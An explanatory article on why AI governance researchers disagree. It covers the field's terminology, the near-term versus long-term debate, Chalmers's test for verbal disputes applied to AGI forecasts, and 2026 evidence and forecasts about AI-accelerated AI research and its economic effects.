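# Why AI governance researchers disagree, and why they lack a shared vocabulary

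## AI governance research and the people who do it

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also refers to the study of them. Researchers in the field disagree about how fast AI will advance, what it will do to society and which problems need attention first. They also use several central terms in different senses, so an outsider who hears two of them argue often cannot tell whether they expect different things to happen or only mean different things by a word.

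Even "governance" has two meanings. In the talk slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2019) defined it descriptively as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. He defined it normatively as a good set of such processes, where good usually means "effective, legitimate, inclusive, adaptive". A company's bad internal rule on when to release a new model therefore counts as governance in the descriptive sense but is a failure of governance in the normative sense.

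*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, divides the research into roughly three kinds. Some researchers try to clarify the problem by estimating when powerful systems might arrive, who is likely to build them and how they could cause harm. Others map the options by working out who has influence over AI (companies, chip suppliers, states, standards bodies) and what each of them could do with it. The rest argue for particular measures, such as licences for developers, a pause in development or a new international body. Maas guessed that the review covered at most about 70 per cent of the work, partly because so much of it is unpublished.

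### Who does the research

*Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Miles Brundage wrote in 2017 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a good picture of the early field. It listed the places where a newcomer could find work. Researchers on near-term questions worked at universities such as Oxford, Berkeley and Stanford, at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, at companies from Google to Tencent, and in government agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which dealt with drones. The list for research on much more advanced AI had only eight entries, and Brundage called it nearly comprehensive. It included two centres at Cambridge, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

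Brundage estimated that less than a tenth of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. He did not explain how he reached this figure, but the number of people doing such work was certainly small. GovAI had "almost a dozen" members at the time of 80,000 Hours' interview with its director, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) acknowledged funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, and described the field as "in its infancy".

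Interest in regulating AI grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*. Governments then set up research institutes. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to test the most capable models. AI companies also employ policy researchers, who study rules that would bind their employers.

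Economists model how AI could affect growth, wages and employment. Forecasters estimate when AI might gain new capabilities. According to Maas, they draw on surveys of AI specialists, the track record of past predictions, platforms where generalists compete at forecasting, and estimates of the computing power a given system would need.

### Names for the field

In 2017 people in the field mostly used the terms "AI strategy" and "AI policy". Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because many of the decision-makers are outside government. He considered AI strategy the part of AI policy that deals with big-picture questions, including whether a few actors or many should have advanced AI.

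Other writers drew the boundaries differently. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), best known for its 101 definitions of advanced AI, also collects definitions of the field's names. In one, AI strategy is the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, and governance is one dimension of it, alongside economics, ethics and military affairs. Another writer used "AI policy" only for concrete measures, such as codes of conduct, standards and laws, and the research behind them. Someone who "worked on AI policy" might therefore have drafted a code of conduct or studied how societies make decisions.

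"AI governance" was also at first the name of only one part of the field. In the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, it is the last of three headings, after "technical landscape" and "AI politics", and covers the options for global governance and what to work towards. Dafoe (2018) then gave the name to the whole field in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the Oxford centre. The subject hardly changed, since his definition of AI governance, the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", is almost word for word the one that others had used for AI strategy.

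The agenda has three clusters of questions, which Dafoe explained by comparing them to building a new city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI can do and what it needs, much as a builder has to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the competing motives of companies, governments and publics, which Dafoe compared to those of the city's developers, businesses and residents. Ideal governance covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, which correspond to the city's master plan. Dafoe also separated governance from AI safety, where researchers work on the technical questions of how to build AI. Governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

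Dafoe said plainly in his preface that he had concentrated on extreme risks. He named four sources of catastrophe:

- totalitarian rule that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to undo;
- war between great powers;
- superhuman systems whose aims do not fit human values;
- competition so fierce that everyone gradually gives up what they care about in order to keep pace.

He added that he was not implying that these outcomes were likely, or even that the most important risks were the extreme ones. He was writing for readers who already prioritised extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. So the broad name "AI governance" came to be used for a narrower research programme. A scholar who studies biased hiring software and asks which institutions should control it could fairly call that work AI governance, but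 would find little of it in an agenda about extreme risks.

Later writers added adjectives to "AI governance". Among the definitions that Maas collected, "long-term AI governance" covers distant AI systems and any nearer ones, including present-day systems, that could affect the long-term future. "Longtermist AI governance" is work motivated by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight. Two people could therefore write the same paper on export controls while only one of them was doing longtermist AI governance.

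Maas adopted the name "advanced AI governance" but defined it broadly, to cover the systems of rules that affect "existing and future AI systems". He included studies of today's AI by people with no interest in catastrophe, and even histories of other technologies, as long as they helped with some part of the problem. What counts as "advanced" also changes over time. When Dafoe used "advanced AI" in 2018, he meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2018, a level the leading models of 2026 passed long ago.

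### Present harms and future catastrophes

These adjectives came from a dispute between people worried about existing AI and people worried about what AI might become. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" and traced both back through the history of computer science. Early researchers expected machines to think at a human level soon, and in 1965 I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines. When the predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see grand forecasts as bad for their reputations. The dispute revived in the 2010s, when deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, began to work well and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014)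 that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence.

The exchanges were sometimes bitter. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that fears about advanced AI distracted people from the racism and sexism that developers were already building into algorithms. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Baum thought that one group of futurists started from the moral premise that future lives count as much as present ones, and that there could be far more of them. He found it ironic that these futurists tended to pass over racial bias, since opposition to it also rests on a principle of equality. His descriptions of the two factions are informed impressions from reading their work and talking to them, and he did not count how many people held each view.

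*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the divide between "two seemingly separate communities" a mistake. It described one as concerned with immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other with less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. The paper gave each community a practical reason to read the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect long-term outcomes, and people working on today's problems could use the other community's forecasts and contingency plans. Other researchers later tried to measure how separate the communities were.

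That argument leaves the two labels standing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the labels themselves. They compared published definitions and found that "near-term" and "long-term" ran together four separate differences:

- **Capabilities:** whether a researcher studies current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects in question are immediate or lie far in the future.
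- **Certainty:** whether people already understand the problem fairly well or can only speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether the researcher looks at harms of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and a single author could shift from one to another. Brundage, for example, defined short-term issues by date, as those "society is grappling with today", and long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI would have to be. He conceded that the distinction was "not very solid", because supposedly long-term issues might arrive sooner than many people expected.

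A chart of AI capabilities against impacts reveals a neglected area, the lasting effects of AI that already exists. An algorithm in use now could entrench an inequality for generations, which makes the problem near-term by capability and long-term by impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in this area. They put the work of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. GovAI's work covered the whole range of capabilities but mostly concerned distant effects.

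Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a case in which the two-camp picture misled someone. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the danger now. This is one well-documented misunderstanding, and the comparison of definitions draws on only a handful of texts. Together they show that the labels mix different things, but not how often this leads researchers to misunderstand one another.

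### Three questions

Three questions may describe the disagreement better than the labels "near-term" and "long-term" do. Most of the beliefs that Prunkl and Whittlestone found behind researchers' choices bear on one of the three.

Researchers' priorities depend partly on their view of AI's capability trajectory, meaning what AI systems will be able to do and when. Someone who expects rapid or sudden progress has a reason to prepare for it now, while someone who expects slow progress sees time to deal with today's problems first.

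Researchers who expect the same AI systems in the same year can still disagree about the consequences, such as whether the loss of privacy would permanently damage society or whether advanced AI could threaten human survival.

A strategic priority is a choice about where limited time, money and influence should go first. It depends on values as well as forecasts. A person who believes that the worst-off should be helped first will probably study AI and social justice, whatever they think of more speculative dangers. Priorities also depend on what a researcher thinks the work can achieve. Ng's remark about Mars, for example, mainly expressed doubt that anyone could work productively on such a remote problem.

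An answer to any of these questions can mislead if people use its terms in different senses. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two years later Dafoe used the term for AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and said he meant impacts "of intermediate magnitude". If AI allowed one country to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, while most people's work and daily lives went on much as before, it would be transformative by Dafoe's definition, because it had radically shifted power, but probably not by Karnofsky's. The two men could therefore disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035 while expecting the same events.

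## How to tell a disagreement about the world from one about words

Karnofsky and Dafoe both wrote down what they meant by "transformative AI", so a reader can see how their definitions differ. Most people who argue about AI never define their terms. A reader then has to work out from the arguments whether the two sides expect different things, want different things or mean different things by the same word.

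### Five kinds of premise

A premise is a claim that someone relies on to reach a conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises into five kinds to count them in podcast interviews about AI risk. Two people can disagree about a premise of any kind, and what might help them agree depends on which kind it is. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of premise | What it concerns | Example | What could settle it |
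|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | What is true now | "Most leading developers let outsiders test their models before release." | Data |
| Forecast | What will be true | "By 2030 an AI system will be able to shut down a power grid without human help." | Time |
| Cause | What leads to what | "Licensing AI developers would drive them abroad." | Research |
| Value | What is desirable | "Stopping discrimination today matters more than reducing a small risk of catastrophe." | Negotiation |
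| Definition | What a word means | "A model is open source only if its developer publishes the training data." | Translation |

Koçak and colleagues treat a forecast as a factual claim about the future, so in principle people can settle a disagreement about it by waiting. But a government writing rules for 2030 has to decide before then, and in practice people debate a forecast by arguing about the present facts and causes it is based on.

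Real disputes often mix several kinds of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio had said about AI and employment. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the job losses would correct themselves without government action, which are both causal questions. They also disagreed about questions of value, including whether a transition that is good on average justifies government action. Economic research could help answer the causal questions, but Altman and Dalio could accept all of its results and still disagree about values.

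Speakers often don't define their terms, presumably because they think the meanings are obvious, so differences of definition are easy to miss. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, ended a Google event in 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Many people use "singularity" for a point at which machines improve themselves faster than humans can follow. In a Semafor interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, Hassabis explained that he uses the word to mean "the era that we're in". Anyone who wanted to dispute his claim would first need to know that definition.

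### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers opens *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? If "go round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved. Chalmers calls a dispute like this verbal because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

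James ended the argument by supplying two definitions. People often cannot define the words they use, however, so Chalmers proposed a test that does not need definitions. He calls it the method of elimination, and it has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to restate their disagreement in the words that remain, and look for a claim that they still dispute.
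3. If they find one, the original dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about the new claim instead. If they find none, it was probably only about the word.

The new claim has to be part of the old dispute. As a rough check, Chalmers asks whether reasonable parties who settled the new claim would then agree on the original sentence too. In an argument about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer, the parties can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, and the answer would do much to settle the argument. In an argument about whether Pluto is a planet, parties who agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit will struggle to find anything else to dispute without the word "planet". They could still argue about how astronomers ought to use words, but Chalmers does not count that, because it bears on whether Pluto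 is a planet only through what "planet" should mean.

Chalmers offers a shortcut for arguments about what something *is*. One person might think freedom is the ability to do what one wants, while another thinks it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these "freedom 1" and "freedom 2" and ask whether they disagree about either one, for example about whether moral responsibility requires freedom 2.

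The result applies only to the people who took the test. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another, depending on what else each pair agrees about. A researcher can therefore use the test to show that a particular exchange about AGI was verbal, but not that "the debate about AGI" is.

### Two forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed exact definition. Suppose one researcher, Ana, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 70 per cent, and another, Ben, puts it at 15 per cent. They seem to hold very different views of how AI's capabilities will develop, and a minister who heard them both might conclude that the experts have no idea.

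A colleague bans the term "AGI" and asks them about particular abilities instead. They give these odds that an AI system will have each ability by the end of 2030:

| Ability | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fix most faults in a large computer program unaided | 95% | 95% |
| Do any desk job as well as a typical worker | 70% | 70% |
| Do any job, including physical ones, as well as a typical worker | 15% | 15% |

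Ana was using "AGI" for AI that can do any desk job, and Ben for AI that can do any job at all. They don't disagree about 2030. A system that can do any job can also do any desk job. The difference between their original answers, 70 − 15 = 55 per cent, is therefore the chance they both give to AI being able to do every desk job but not every physical one, which only Ana would call AGI.

The colleague has to ask about combinations of abilities as well as single ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to replace a programmer by 2030, and the same chance that it will be able to replace a lawyer. Ana expects one breakthrough to bring both abilities or neither, so she puts the chance of an AI that can do both jobs at 50 per cent. Ben thinks the two abilities are independent, so he puts it at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If both define AGI as AI that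 can do both jobs, they will give different odds of AGI despite agreeing about each job. They disagree about the world, specifically about whether progress in one kind of work brings progress in others.

Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. If Ana and Ben had both said 40 per cent while keeping their original definitions, they would have seemed to agree, although Ben's estimate would have been for much more capable machines.

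Many disputes are only partly verbal. Suppose Ana puts the chance of AI that can do any desk job at 70 per cent and the chance of AI that can do any job at 25 per cent, while Ben puts them at 40 and 15 per cent. If Ana uses "AGI" to mean the first kind of AI and Ben uses it to mean the second, their forecasts for AGI will be 70 and 15 per cent, a gap of 55 points. They would be 30 points apart if both used Ana's definition and 10 points apart if both used Ben's, so no single figure measures how much of the 55-point gap is real. They would do better to argue about the two forecasts separately.

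The replacement words can also be ambiguous. Ana might think an AI "can do" a job if a manager checks its work every day, while Ben might require it to work alone for a year. Chalmers advises repeating the test on the new words. In forecasting, Ana and Ben can reasonably stop once they reach a description they would both check the same way, such as a specified trial with named judges and a closing date.

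The test fails for a few words. Two people might disagree about whether it would be wrong to build a machine that can suffer. If they can't use "wrong", "bad", "ought" or any similar word, they may have no way to state their disagreement, but that doesn't show they were arguing about a word. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and involve only very basic concepts, but several of the values in AI governance could be among those concepts.

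Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is correctly diagnosed as merely verbal, the proper response is to declare it over. If the diagnosis is wrong, declaring it over dismisses a real disagreement as semantics. The parties may fail to find a restated claim because there is none, or because they did not look for long enough.

### Disputes over usage

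Sometimes both parties know that they use a word differently, and they are arguing about which use should prevail. Chalmers counts these disputes over usage as verbal but not *merely* verbal, because something important depends on the outcome. His examples include the words in laws and contracts, and words such as "torture" and "terrorism", which change people's attitudes to whatever they describe.

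Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would make developers of "frontier models" pay for outside safety tests. A company's lobbyist argues that its newest model is not a frontier model, and a campaigner argues that it is. They agree about how much computing power the company used and how the model scored on every test, and each knows what the other means by "frontier". Translating between their definitions therefore won't settle the dispute. Banning the word is still useful, because it brings out the practical question of whether this company should have to pay for the tests. The answer depends on cause and effect, such as whether the tests would prevent accidents, and on values, such as how much added safety would justify the cost.

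Once the bill becomes law, a judge cannot avoid the term "frontier model", because the company's duties depend on whether its model is one. The judge has to decide what the term means even if nobody disputes the facts.

Names for research fields can cause similar disputes. If a foundation offers grants for "AI safety", a researcher who studies biased hiring software has good reason to argue that the term covers her work. Another applicant may fear that a broad definition will leave less money for research on catastrophic accidents. The two may agree about what each project involves and still be right to care about the name, because the foundation will use it to decide which projects to fund.

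### Google DeepMind's two statements

Two statements from Google DeepMind in late 2026 show how the test works. Both concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. In October the company assessed a new model in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where one finding is headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In an interview that the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains in quality and the faster releases, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

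Other accounts of the interview differ in emphasis. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, wrote that self-improvement was "driving the recent leap". The Hong Kong site unwire.hk, in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026), reported that Kavukcuoglu attributed the progress only partly to self-improvement and gave no figure for its effect.

With "recursive self-improvement" banned, at least three claims could take its place.

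**AI does some of the work of building the next AI.** This is a common use of the phrase. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report on an interview with Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, took it this way. It explained that models can help researchers write code and design experiments without changing the models' own code. In this sense, the two statements agree. According to a Russian summary, ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), Google DeepMind's October findings included the partial automation of its research, and AI was writing more than 75 per cent of its production code.

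Neither statement claims that AI improves itself without people, so again there is no conflict. The phrase "machines that improve themselves", in The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, could easily give that impression. In October, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work. Kavukcuoglu promised that Google would never fully give up human oversight, and Faisal noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

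**AI's help makes progress faster.** OpenAI used this sense in *Research acceleration* (2026), defining recursive self-improvement as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Under this definition, the statements do seem to clash.

Some of the clash comes from the word "significant". Google DeepMind used a survey of 12 senior staff and an index that combines 92 tests of its models. ixbt.com reports that the index grew by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it. The index is therefore consistent with either no speed-up or a fairly large one.

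The two statements also rest on different comparisons. Acceleration is judged against past progress, while AI's contribution is judged against what the company would have achieved without AI. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help could be all that keeps progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without causing any acceleration.

The remaining conflict is about Argon, which scored above the index's trend. In October, Google DeepMind credited this to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI. But according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with part of the leap in all four Gemini 4 models, including Argon. He also gave much of the credit to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, which is closer to the October explanation. The causal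 question still in dispute is whether Argon would have been clearly worse, or later, without AI's help. The October explanation has better support, since the company gave measurements for it and Kavukcuoglu gave none, but a survey of 12 people and an inconclusive index don't settle the question.

Research can address this kind of question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data from Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main rivals. The news agency AP reported that METR asked separately whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI's help was much of the reason. They confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but warned that the speed-up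 might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. A similar study at Google DeepMind could test the company's October claim that computing power explains Argon's score.

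## Disagreement about AI progress and its economic effects

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and several forecasters soon moved their predicted dates earlier. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. In the spring, a panel of experts had given 2050 as their middle estimate for a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

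### What each forecast predicts

The 2050 estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the AI Futures Project staff's new dates. A third group, Sentinel, also revised its forecast that month, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026).

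| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, an even chance by 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, an even chance by 2047 |
| Panel experts | AI has an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | An even chance by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
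| AI Futures Project | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028; previously 2031 |

The panel's AGI question has the most conditions. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The event counts as having happened only when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. The institute gives a shorter definition in a footnote. It sets no limit on cost but requires AI to beat "the top human performance", so an AI that beat nine professionals in ten, but not the best one, could meet only the longer definition.

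A Superhuman AI Researcher, by contrast, has to be good at only one occupation. It would count even if it were a poor lawyer.

The panel's 2050 date is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80 per cent likely. Multiplying the two medians gives an overall chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050. The experts also gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

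Nobody has asked both groups the same question, but their answers allow a rough estimate of how much definitions matter. Top-Expert-Dominating AI resembles the panel's AGI and is, if anything, harder to achieve. The AI Futures Project gives it roughly an even chance before 2028, so switching to this definition moves the group's date by perhaps a year. The panel's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's conditions about price, sale and agreement could account for a few more years, or longer if a company kept its best system to itself, but they are unlikely to account for decades. Most of the gap is therefore probably a real difference in what the two groups expected.

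Some of that difference may come from timing. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and until November Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for around 2030. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which the panel was not asked to assume.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other events that people mean by "timelines", including AI's first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He also uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher and puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Because he and the group share this definition, they disagree about how likely the event is, though not by much.

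### Trends, bottlenecks and feedback

Many forecasts start from METR's "time horizon". METR estimates how long human experts need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds, say, half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In early 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

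Forecasters who accept these measurements can still extend the trend differently. Suppose an AI needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, to replace a programmer. That is a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes six months, AI reaches that horizon in late 2029. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, AI reaches it about a year earlier. On the second assumption, the horizon would pass every finite length within five years, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on adds up to 60 months.

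Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about whether to expect such an accelerating curve. They were also unsure whether any horizon, however long, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. They therefore looked for other measures and came to prefer one based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

Others expect a bottleneck to slow the trend. AI might write code quickly, for example, but progress could still depend on scarce computing power or on "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. But people who are cautious about extending trends do not always predict later dates. Epoch AI, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level but poorly for tasks it cannot do at all. It expects most of the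 future economic gains to come from the second group, so a forecaster who only extended current trends would badly underestimate AI's effects.

The largest disagreement is about whether AI's help will make AI research faster and faster. If it does, forecasts based on past trends will underestimate progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's help explained perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

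Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone had therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. They then tried several ways of predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
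- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

The methods give similar dates, but they rely heavily on evidence from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

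Outsiders cannot check much of that evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". The redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration. This is evidence that the acceleration can continue, but readers have to take it on trust. The acceleration is also clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The scores of public models could equally show a single jump in 2026 followed by the old rate of progress.

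### Tasks a computer can mark

METR measured Anthropic's progress with well-specified tests. A benchmark, meaning a standard test for comparing AI models, usually needs answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much human work has no such answers. For example, colleagues can argue for years about whether a research project was worth starting.

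In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks have misled forecasters for this reason. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that AI could handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends suggested. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's mostly come from different companies.

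Both could be right about what they measured. AI may be improving very quickly at tasks a computer can mark and more slowly at everything else. The implications for the future then depend on how much of AI research a computer can mark. If trying many ideas and keeping those that raise a model's score is enough to make progress, AI could speed up its own development while remaining mediocre at open-ended work. If progress depends on judgements that nobody can check for months, the speed-up should be smaller.

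### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts offer some help in deciding whom to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress and various catastrophes. In a September 2025 paper on the results, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuaLITY (understanding of long texts).

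The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a similar mistake by the institute's current panel. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The error looks smaller when counted in problems, because the set had only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

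In the eighth wave, the panel also predicted METR's time horizon, this time at an 80 per cent success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

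Specialists have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50 per cent time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. However, the measurement had become very imprecise, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

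Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Readers would have forecast well if they had expected what company heads predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

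The AI Futures Project has made the opposite mistake. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They have since moved their dates earlier, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

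This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's benchmark scores will rise slowly. It is weaker evidence about AGI or economic growth, because most of the results come from benchmarks, where AI may be improving fastest. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress on every benchmark could still be right that office work will change slowly.

### How quickly institutions change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make that case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A better diagnostic system, for example, does little to shorten the time a hospital needs to train its staff, connect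 the system to its records and decide who is liable for a mistake.

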